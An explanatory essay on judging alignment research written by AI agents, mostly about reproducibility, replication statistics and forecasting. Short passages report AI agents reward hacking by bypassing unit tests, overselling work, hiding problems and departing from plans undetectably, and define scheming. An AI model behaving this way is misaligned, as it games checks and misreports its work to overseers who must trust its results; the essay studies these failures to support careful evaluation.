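# How to evaluate alignment research produced by AI systems

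## What is being judged, and the terms used to judge it

Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes the goal as powerful systems that "reliably act as we intend them to, without unintended or harmful behaviours". People used to do all of this work, but AI research agents now do some of it. These agents are language models with tools that plan, run and report research over many steps, and somebody has to decide whether to believe their reports. Mistakes here can be unusually serious. If an error makes a training run fail in ordinary AI development, the developers try again, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that an error in the case for a system's safety may leave no second try.

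### Four kinds of research output

A research output is anything research produces for others to use. Alignment outputs vary a lot, and a check that works well on one kind may be useless on another.

A training method with a score is the easiest to judge. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by the "performance gap recovered". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains this as a scale from 0, where the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it possibly could. If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model at its best would answer 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75.

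Somebody has to interpret the findings of an experiment on model behaviour. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) language models on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. A reader has to ask whether the effect is real, what in the training caused it, and whether other models would react the same way.

An evaluator may have nothing to run when checking a conceptual argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents with no wish to sabotage anything could still lead their developers to believe that a dangerous model is safe. No experiment in the paper settles this, so the reader has to weigh the argument's premises and the steps of its reasoning.

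An overall safety assessment draws on all of these. Bowkis and colleagues use the term for a combined estimate of how likely a model is to be safe. In their set-up, it is the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, a compilation of evidence, or just one person's judgement. They suggest that an early example could consist of many experiments in which a model behaves well across diverse situations, plus evidence from the model's internal workings.

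### How an agent gets from a question to a paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that works in four phases. It first proposes research directions within a field that the user names, and drops any idea too close to the existing literature. Next it runs experiments and takes notes on them in the style of a lab journal. In the version that writes its code from scratch, this phase ends with ablations, which are runs that leave out one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. The system then fills in a blank conference template section by section, and queries a database of papers over 20 rounds to find citations, writing a justification for each. Finally, an automated reviewer grades the manuscript.

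Other systems divide the work among several agents. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents for ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Its planning agent turns a proposal into an ordered list of tasks. Baselines (existing methods to compare against) come before the main experiments, and further analysis starts only if the main result holds up. Before drafting begins, another agent works out which claims the results can support and links each claim to its experiment. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human deals only with a management agent, while a critic and a reviewer comment on the research agent's work.

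Pipelines like these routinely produce much of what readers have long taken as signs of careful work. A credibility marker is a visible feature from which a reader infers quality, such as citations, ablations, caveats, formal notation or acceptance at a venue. Markers were presumably useful in part because they were tedious to fake without doing the work, but most of that effort is no longer needed. When volunteers reviewed the FARS papers, a quarter of the reviews praised thorough ablation studies, yet fewer than a fifth rated the paper good enough to accept. On a scale from 1 to 4, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00.

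In the same deployment, reviewing fell behind writing. FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, a little over 17 days, at about $1,120 each. Thirteen dealt with AI safety and alignment, which was not among the nine starting topics. Tang and colleagues recruited reviewers through an open call. They chose 88 of the 583 applicants, and 55 of those delivered at least one review. After about three weeks, 26 papers still had no review and another 45 had only one.

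Anthropic expects something similar for alignment research as a whole, where the core bottleneck could shift from the supply of good ideas to evaluation. Yamada and colleagues warn that automated papers may overwhelm peer review, and Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers who have to rush through a large volume of work will catch fewer of the mistakes in it. AI reviewers can do some of the reading, but someone then has to evaluate how well they review.

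### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers have long addressed doubts about a paper by repeating the work, but they have used inconsistent terms for it. For example, the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that works on research practices, led several "Reproducibility projects" that collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives clearer definitions.

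Take a paper which reports that a new training method halves a model's rate of deceptive answers.

- **Reproducibility** means getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. Someone reruns the authors' scripts on the authors' data and again sees the rate halve.
- **Robustness** means reaching the same conclusion from the same data under other reasonable analyses. Someone adopts a different but defensible rule for what counts as deceptive, and the rate still falls by about half.
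- **Replicability** means getting the same finding from new data. Someone writes fresh questions, or trains other models with the method, and finds the effect there too.

A result that succeeds on one of the three measures may still fail on another. For example, a script with a bug will reproduce perfectly, giving the same wrong number every time. The Center for Open Science found that the three measures were only modestly correlated in SCORE, a large project on the social and behavioural sciences that reported its main results in 2026.

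A machine-learning paper usually provides, at most, the code and data needed for a reproduction, and often nobody has rerun them. Even this much is far from standard in other fields. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that in the social and behavioural sciences, most results reproduce when authors share data and code, but most papers do not share them. Ablations mainly show which parts of a method contribute to its performance, though they can look like robustness checks. Results on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a score) come closer to replication, except that the authors chose the benchmarks and decided which ones to report.

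None of the three establishes whether a claim is true. The Center for Open Science says the same of credibility, a term it uses for whether a finding is worth taking seriously.

### Proxies, hidden tests and cheating

Developers want to know how a model will behave once it has real power to do harm, but they cannot safely give it that power to find out, and repeating safer tests does not solve this problem. Researchers therefore use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as an honesty benchmark, for whether a deployed model would behave well. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported on agents it had scored by the "percentage of safety gap closed", meaning how far the agents' methods moved a model towards a perfect score on benchmarks for failures such as deception. Anthropic acknowledged that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

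A held-out test is data or a benchmark that the researcher never sees and that others use only to check the result. It guards against a method that has merely adapted to the quirks of the visible benchmark. It gives much less protection against a bad proxy. For example, if one type of honesty benchmark misses the dishonesty that matters, a hidden benchmark of the same type will probably miss it too.

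Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Carlsmith's example is a model that bypasses unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. A model can cheat this way without any larger plan, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell the cheating from success.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The room for this kind of error depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

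Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge. Whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, is hard to reduce to a rule, but people judge it well. The harder cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists slowly abandoned the aether through experiment and a better theory. Alignment researchers would have less time to correct a mistaken belief that a model is safe to deploy.

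The training method with a score is near the crisp end, and the conceptual argument and the overall safety assessment are near the fuzzy one. Experiments on behaviour are harder to place. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate them about as well as they evaluate physics or biology, because new experiments can test competing interpretations, and worries more about conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are less comfortable, noting that even work that looks crisp contains many small judgement calls. In automated red teaming, where an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model, a person or an AI must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results.

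Much of this disagreement goes away once readers separate two claims that a single paper may make. The first, such as "this model lied in 30% of these tests", can be checked by ordinary scientific methods. The second, such as "so a more capable successor would lie in deployment", uses the test results as a proxy for how a different model would behave in real use, and checking the first claim more carefully does little to show whether the second is true.

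### Output, process and the strength of evidence

Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. One can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or by considering the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. The same story would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could easily have invented it.

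Reviewers often don't need to investigate how a human colleague did the research, because they can usually assume the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They only need to catch honest mistakes. That assumption is less safe for AI agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and often seem to put effort into making sloppy or incomplete outputs look good. Agents leave records that human researchers seldom do, including code, logs and intermediate files. But as Tang and colleagues observe, an agent that both runs the experiment and reports on it can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect afterwards.

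Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much Bob's story, or a table of ablations, is worth. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In its odds form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a quarter of the papers on some topic are sound, so the odds of soundness are 1 to 3. Suppose also that 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones include careful ablations. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so a paper with ablations has odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of being sound. Now suppose agents write the papers and add ablations almost by default, to 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. The ratio drops to about 1.06, and a paper with ablations has a 26% chance of being sound, barely above the initial 25%, even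 though it looks the same to the reader. Checking for more markers of soundness does not help much if one writing program adds them all, because multiplying their ratios would count nearly the same evidence several times.

So the value of a check depends on how easily unsound research could pass it. Which checks are still informative when the author can give the work any appearance?

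## Which features of a paper predict that its findings replicate

To learn how well a feature of a paper predicts replication, someone has to repeat many studies and compare the papers that held up with those that did not. Social scientists have done this extensively. Nearly all the studies they repeated were published before language models could write papers, so the results show how informative each feature was when people did the work themselves.

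### What happened when researchers repeated 274 claims

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest of these tests, run by the SCORE project. The project drew a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in well-known journals, and chose only claims of positive results that rested on a statistical test of human data. The replication teams reused the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The teams used large enough samples that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one the original paper reported.

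The teams finished replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. A replication usually counts as successful if its result is statistically significant and has the same pattern as the original. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no true effect, is below 0.05. By this standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated, while 24 gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate falls to 49.3% when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect explained 1% of the variation in the outcome rather than about 6%.

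The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from testing whether the original estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval, which a real effect will often fail if the original study exaggerated its size. The highest comes from pooling the two studies and testing whether the combined effect is significant, which is lenient because the pooled data include the original positive result.

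Even a large replication often fails to settle whether a particular finding is sound. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates how often common definitions of replication success would give the correct answer at SCORE's sample sizes, which had a median of 218 observations for original studies and 556 for replications. None was reliable when the true effect was zero or small. One test, which checks whether the two effects are nearly equal, worked when both studies had more than about 2,000 observations. A large replication can't fully make up for a small original study, because the original estimate is too noisy for a useful comparison.

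They recommend using both studies to estimate the size of the effect, after correcting the original for having been selected for significance. Across 225 pairs of studies from SCORE, the average correlation was 0.30 in the originals, 0.15 in the replications and 0.19 in their preferred combined estimate. They also sorted 211 of the pairs by whether the true effect was most likely zero, small, medium or large. For 23% of those pairs, none of the four categories reached a probability of 75%.

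Tyner and colleagues compared replication rates only across a few broad categories. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be chance. They found no clear trend by year of publication. Replications that collected new data succeeded about as often as those that used existing data. A companion paper, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the results with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation was only 0.08, though the strongest reached 0.55. Most indicators were therefore almost no help in predicting whether a claim would replicate, but a few may be useful.

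### What a p-value implies about the next study

The p-value is one of the best predictors of whether a finding replicates, and a short calculation shows roughly what to expect from it. The calculation uses z, the original estimate divided by its standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate misses the truth through chance. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96, and a p-value of 0.005 to z = 2.81.

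Suppose a reader had no idea beforehand how big the effect would be and treated every size as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a flat prior. After seeing the study, the reader should believe that the true effect lies somewhere around z, with a variance of 1. A second study of the same size will miss the true effect by its own random error, which also has a variance of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the second estimate should land around z with a standard deviation of √2. The chance that it is significant in the same direction is therefore

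Φ((z − 1.96) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At p = 0.05 the top of the fraction is zero and the chance is 50%. At p = 0.005 the fraction is 0.85 / 1.41 = 0.60, and the chance is about 73%.

Under a flat prior, a finding that only just reaches significance has an even chance of doing so again. That prior is generous because it treats enormous effects as no less likely than small ones, while in most fields small effects are much more common. If true effects instead follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, an estimate of 1.96 is more likely to be a small effect inflated by chance than a large one measured accurately. The best guess at the true effect is then half the estimate, 0.98, and the chance of a significant replication drops to 21% at p = 0.05 and 32% at p = 0.005.

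Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the distribution of true effects in three sets of published experiments. The table compares their results with the flat-prior calculation for replications of the same size as the original.

| Original p-value | Flat prior | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* |
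|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41% | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 73% | 46% | 44% | 33% |

Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding in experimental economics would need a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating. Only 3 of the 18 findings in the sample had a p-value that low. With a flat prior, a p-value of about 0.0016 would be enough. They tested their method on 70 replications, adjusting for the larger samples that replicators tend to use, and it predicted the outcomes about as well as markets in which experts bet on them.

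The percentages are low because many true effects are small and the original studies had too few observations to measure them well. Vu and Faridani prove that journals' preference for significant results is not the cause. If journals publish every study with p = 0.04 and a tenth of those with p = 0.30, the published studies with p = 0.04 still contain the same mixture of large and tiny true effects as all studies with p = 0.04, so their chance of replicating is the same. Selective publication changes which p-values readers see and inflates the average published effect, but it does not change the chance that a result with a given p-value will replicate.

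The proof assumes that publication depends only on the p-value and that the p-value is valid. Researchers violate the second assumption when they try many analyses and report the one that worked, which is called p-hacking. Vu and Faridani point out that mild p-hacking does little damage, because a finding whose true p-value is 0.06 is nearly as likely to replicate as one at 0.049. But someone who runs 20 independent tests where there is no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05, and a reader who sees only that one will greatly overestimate the evidence for an effect.

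The same estimates show why a failed replication is weaker evidence than a successful one. For a finding in experimental economics with p = 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the probability that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. As likelihood ratios, a success favours a real effect by roughly nine to one, and a failure favours a near-zero effect by only about 1.4 to one, because small studies often fail even when the effect is real. For a finding with p = 0.05 in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the probability of a near-zero effect is much higher, at 76%, and is still 21% after a successful replication.

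### A model trained on past replications

A statistical model can test whether other features of a paper improve the prediction. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues assembled 131 replications from four projects in psychology and economics, 56 of them successful. For each original study, they recorded statistical features, such as the sample size, effect size and p-value, and descriptive ones, such as citations, the paper's length, and the number and past success of its authors. They also included what was known about the planned replication.

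They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first check whether the sample size is below some cut-off, then whether the effect is an interaction, and so on until it reaches a prediction. Each tree uses a random subset of the features. On studies not used in training, the forest was right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures and 56% of the successes. Nobody could reach 100%, because even a replication of a genuine effect sometimes misses it by chance. If every replication had a 90% chance of detecting a genuine effect, a forecaster who knew which effects were genuine would still be wrong about one in ten of them.

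The model's accuracy depends on the threshold the user sets for predicting that a finding will replicate. An editor who accepts only papers with a predicted probability above 0.7 would let through about 10% of the findings that fail to replicate, but would reject many that do replicate. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep more than 90% of the findings that replicate, but let through almost 70% of those that don't. An ROC curve plots the share of findings kept among those that replicate against the share let through among those that don't, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, summarises the model's performance across all thresholds.

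AUC is also the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen finding that replicates than to a randomly chosen one that does not. Suppose three papers that replicate score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two that do not score 0.5 and 0.2. The paper that replicates scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Altmejd and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77.

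They also registered predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had repeated them. The model got 15 right (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. This is reassuring about overfitting, but predicting success every time would have got 13 right. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 48% to 89%. On SCORE's larger sample, none of three newer automated methods was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

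### Features that predict replication

In Altmejd and colleagues' model, the p-value, the effect size and "post-hoc power" mattered most for predicting replication. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Post-hoc power is the power calculated by taking the study's own estimate as the true effect. This makes it another form of the p-value, so reporting it tells the reader nothing beyond the p-value itself.

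The relevant power is a study's chance of detecting the true effect, which depends on its sample size. Vu and Faridani applied a version of their method to a larger collection of economics papers. At p = 0.05, the chance of a significant replication was 34% for randomised trials and between 43% and 50% for observational studies. Observational studies tend to have larger samples, and differences in median sample size account for most of the gap, so it gives little reason to conclude that they are better designed.

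Larger original effects replicated more often, but effect size was less strongly correlated with replication (0.26) than the p-value was (0.38 in absolute value). The z-statistic grows with both the effect size and the square root of the sample size, so if two papers have the same p-value, the one with the larger effect has the smaller sample. A large effect from a small study with p = 0.04 is not a good sign, because a small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large.

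Main effects replicate more often than interactions. A main effect is the influence of one variable, such as "this training method reduces deception". An interaction means that the influence depends on something else, as in "this method reduces deception in large models but not in small ones". In Altmejd and colleagues' data, only 8 of the 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Learning that a claim is an interaction therefore cuts the odds of replication to about a third of what they were, while learning that it is a main effect raises them by about half.

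Interactions replicate less often than main effects partly because they are harder to measure precisely. In an experiment that splits its participants evenly into four groups, the main effect compares one half with the other, while the interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the participants. Its standard error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many participants. Researchers who hoped for an effect in everybody may also report an interaction after finding the effect only in a subgroup. Altmejd and colleagues caution that the replications of interactions may have had too little power, which would exaggerate the gap.

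A paper's wording also helps predict whether its findings replicate, but it adds only a little to what other features predict. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues analysed 299 studies that researchers had tried to replicate. A model that used each study's statistics, topic, authors and similar information had an AUC of 0.696, and adding the study's text raised this to 0.725. The text improved predictions in about 70% of 10,000 random splits of the data, so the gain is probably real but small. The abstract alone was much less informative.

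Replicable studies tended to have longer sentences, more numbers and quantifying words, and more expressions of certainty. Studies that did not replicate tended to have more vague pronouns, future tense and positive words such as "strong" and "best". Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about which of their results are solid, and that it shows in their writing. In six papers that contained both a study that replicated and one that did not, most of the noticeable differences in wording followed the same pattern, which is consistent with this explanation. If they are right, the signal depends on authors having such a hunch and letting it affect their prose.

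### Features that predict little, or point the wrong way

Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate, and a high count may be a warning sign. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy analysed 80 replications in 2021 and found that papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, as Times Higher Education reported. The gap was 38 to 44 a year for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, although this is based on eight failures and 13 successes. Citations also helped the random forest predict replication, but its ranking of features doesn't show whether higher counts predicted success or failure.

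Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. If so, surprising results would also be less likely to replicate, but the evidence is indirect because citations are only a rough measure of how surprising a result was. A better argument is that, by Bayes' rule, a surprising claim needs more evidence than an ordinary one, even when the two papers are equally careful. If a study's evidence favours a claim by five to one, the claim ends up 83% likely to be true if it started at even odds, but 33% likely if it started at odds of 1 to 10.

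The evidence on journal rank is older and more mixed. In the review *Deep Impact*, Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013) found no correlation between a journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite its articles) and the statistical power of 650 neuroscience studies. Genetic studies in higher-ranked journals reported more exaggerated effects. Retractions were also more common in those journals, but more people read them, so their errors are more likely to be noticed. But two studies of surgery journals found that higher-ranked ones published stronger types of evidence. Brembs and colleagues could not directly test whether journal rank predicts replication, because so few of the preclinical findings they looked at had replicated.

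A finding's p-value is a better guide to whether it will replicate than the name of the journal. The *Nature* and *Science* experiments replicated 62% of the time, which is better than SCORE's average, but they had the lowest replication rate in the table above at every p-value. A third of them had p-values below 0.0001, which seems to explain much of their success.

Studies disagree about whether authors' experience and seniority help predict replication. The large psychology replication project of 2015 found that researchers' experience hardly mattered. Altmejd and colleagues found that author characteristics, taken together, improved their predictions, but they are hesitant about this result because accuracy varied so much between test samples. They also say that leaving out authors' seniority and gender would reduce accuracy only slightly. Longer papers and papers with more authors replicated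 somewhat less often. Probably none of these features affects replication directly, and paper length would stop being informative if authors simply wrote shorter papers.

### Shared data and advance plans

Sharing data and code strongly predicts whether a result can be reproduced from the same data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo et al., 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it from the authors for only 24%. It could test 143 papers, including some whose datasets were rebuilt from public sources. It got exactly the published numbers for 53.6% of these and came at least close for 73.5%, with "close" defined as within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original p-value.

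Papers reproduced far more often when both data and code were available, with 77% reproducing exactly and 91% at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, those figures were 11% and 38%, according to the Center for Open Science. Many of the failures in the second group may be due to methods described too vaguely to follow rather than errors in the results. Careful authors may also be more willing to share, and WesternU notes that more research is needed to establish whether sharing itself improves reproducibility. A reader who only wants to know which numbers to trust can still use the correlation without knowing its cause.

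Whether shared data predicts replication is much less clear. Economists and political scientists share far more data than education researchers do. Miske and colleagues could get data for only about 3% of education papers. Yet in *Assessments of Credibility*, education has the highest estimated replicability of any field (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics has the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). These samples are small, and comparisons between whole fields are weak evidence about individual papers, but the results are a reason not to treat open data as a general sign of quality.

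Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. There is a good argument that it predicts replication, because it limits the search through alternative analyses and so makes a p-value of 0.05 more likely to be accurate. But this is still mostly an inference from how p-values work, since the replication projects provide little direct evidence. The psychology project, for example, repeated studies published in 2008, before preregistration was common in the field, and Herzenstein and colleagues did not include preregistration among their features.

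### Counterparts in machine-learning experiments

SCORE accepted only studies of human data, so its percentages don't apply directly to experiments on language models. The statistical reasoning still applies, but "sample size" covers several quantities. One is the number of test questions, which affects the precision of a benchmark score. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so a two-point improvement could easily be luck. The others are the numbers of models, datasets and random seeds, since a result can depend on which ones the researcher happened to use. A random seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

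Adding more seeds does not make up for having too few models or datasets. Suppose a researcher tests a method on M models and D datasets, with S seeds for each combination. Ignoring the test questions, and assuming that these sources of variation are independent, the standard error of the average gain satisfies

(standard error)² = σ²(model)/M + σ²(dataset)/D + σ²(seed)/(M × D × S)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the gain from one model, dataset or seed to another. Say that these are 2 points for models, 2 for datasets and 1 for seeds. A researcher who can afford 25 runs might use 25 seeds on one model and one dataset, for a standard error of 2.8 points. Five models and five datasets with one seed each would bring it down to 1.3.

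The first design can look far more convincing. If the researcher reports only the variation between seeds, the error bar is 0.2 points, and a gain of two points appears to be ten standard errors from zero. That is a fair measure of whether the gain would reappear with new seeds on the same model and dataset, but the same gain is less than one standard error if the question is whether the method works on other models. The p-value formula from earlier is valid only if the replication varies the same things that the original error bar accounted for.

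Other features have fairly direct equivalents. The effect size is the gain over a baseline, which a researcher can inflate by tuning the baseline badly. An interaction effect is a gain that appears only above a certain model size, or on two benchmarks out of six, and it deserves the same suspicion as in psychology. Preregistration would mean fixing the models, benchmarks and scoring rule before the first run. Shared code and data are, if anything, more useful than in psychology, because rerunning an experiment doesn't require recruiting participants.

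The social features carry over less well to alignment research produced by AI systems. Conference acceptance and citations take the place of journal rank, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to predict replication any better. An AI agent has no career or seniority, so the closest substitute for an author's standing is how well the same agent's earlier results held up. The agent's wording also may not reflect any hunch about which results are solid.

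Alignment research mainly lacks the base rate. Vu and Faridani's percentages come from the distribution of true effects in each field, and at p = 0.05 the chance of replication was two and a half times as high in economics as in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. Their method can estimate that distribution from the original papers alone, so researchers could apply it to alignment experiments if enough papers reported standard errors that accounted for variation across models and datasets as well as seeds. Checking the estimates would still take a few dozen replications.

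## How well people and machines forecast replication

A statistical model such as the one Altmejd and colleagues trained uses only the features it is given. A person who reads the paper may also notice that a survey question is ambiguous or that the claimed effect is implausible, and a group of readers can pool what they notice. Social scientists have tested two main ways of turning such judgements into probabilities, and several teams have tried to use computers to make the forecasts more cheaply.

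### Betting on replications

In a replication prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the study replicates. Anyone who thinks the study has a better than 60% chance of replicating should buy, which raises the price, and anyone who thinks its chances are worse should sell. The organisers treat the final price as the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

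In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Participants could read the original article, the replication plan and a short summary. They first estimated each study's probability of replicating in a survey, then received 10,000 points, worth $50, to bet with. For two weeks they could bet as often as they liked that a price was too low or too high. Between 37 and 56 people traded on each study, and the organisers later paid them according to the replication results.

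With so few traders, a buyer may not find a seller. Some markets therefore use a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each bet. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used a version called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, a trader who moves the price from p to r makes a profit of

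b × ln(r / p) if the study replicates, and b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it does not

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = $10, moving the price from 50% to 70% earns $3.36 if the study replicates and loses $5.11 if it fails. For a trader who believes the chance is 70%, that is an expected profit of 82 cents, and stopping at any other price would give a lower one. Traders therefore do best by moving the price to exactly what they believe, if they can afford to.

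If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets were right about 18 of the 28 studies (64%), and so was the average survey answer. Sixteen of the studies replicated, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. The average price was 70%, well above the replication rate of 57%. Gordon and colleagues pooled earlier markets and found that they were right more often, 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the surveys. Those markets also overestimated the replication rate, by 14 percentage points.

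Chandrashekar and colleagues also point out a much simpler method, which is to sort findings by whether their original p-value was below 0.005. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings below that threshold replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings above it. This method needs no traders and predicted outcomes only somewhat less well than the markets did.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

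The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, uses small groups that talk to each other. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe its four steps:

1. Investigate: each person reads the paper and privately estimates the chance that the claim will replicate, giving a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and reasons.
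2. Discuss: the group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, and questions them.
3. Estimate: each person privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: a formula combines the second estimates into one probability.

Groups usually have four to seven members and a facilitator, and in workshops they averaged less than half an hour per claim. Members never have to agree, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Asking for bounds is meant to make people think of reasons they might be wrong. The formula can be a simple average, or it can give more weight to some people, such as those who offered a wider range of reasons. The project's public dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes the results of 38 such formulas.

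In a pilot, five groups of five people assessed 25 claims, and their combined forecasts were right 84% of the time. Fraser and colleagues warn against relying on this figure. The replication results were already public, so some participants may have known them, and most were psychologists judging papers in their own field.

### How accurate people were

SCORE, the project behind the 274 replicated claims, tested both methods on a larger scale. Replication Markets, a separate team, used surveys and betting, while repliCATS used its discussion groups. Each team made forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 large replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76 (random guessing would give about 0.5). The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly,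 and repliCATS 68%.

The gap in accuracy between the two methods is about two papers out of 37, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of over seven points. The New York Times (2026) reported a similar success rate over 132 replications, which would make the estimate more precise, but Mody and colleagues themselves report 37. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% and 78%, using the best-performing version of each method. Those figures are probably a bit high, because nobody could have known beforehand which version would do best.

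Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, studied harder material, collecting 100 claims from preprints (papers posted before peer review) that appeared in the first months of the pandemic. Replicators tested 29 claims with enough statistical power, and 19 replicated. The forecasters were 88 beginners, all or nearly all undergraduates, and 98 more experienced people, mostly doctoral students and researchers. Both groups used the repliCATS procedure.

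Experienced participants were no better than beginners at classifying claims. After discussion, individual beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and experienced individuals 61%. When the researchers combined estimates within groups, the figures were 66% and 64%. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both beginners and experienced participants did better than chance on most measures, where chance means a coin toss. However, always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated. The forecasts also correlated only weakly with the outcomes, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and neither correlation was significantly different from zero.

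Neither experience with research on research nor scores on a statistics quiz helped to identify the better forecasters. This is weak evidence against expertise in general, because the experienced participants knew about research methods, but few people are experts on topics as narrow as COVID-19 humour in Italy during lockdown. Also, 13 of the replications used existing datasets, while the forecasters had been thinking about a direct repeat of the study.

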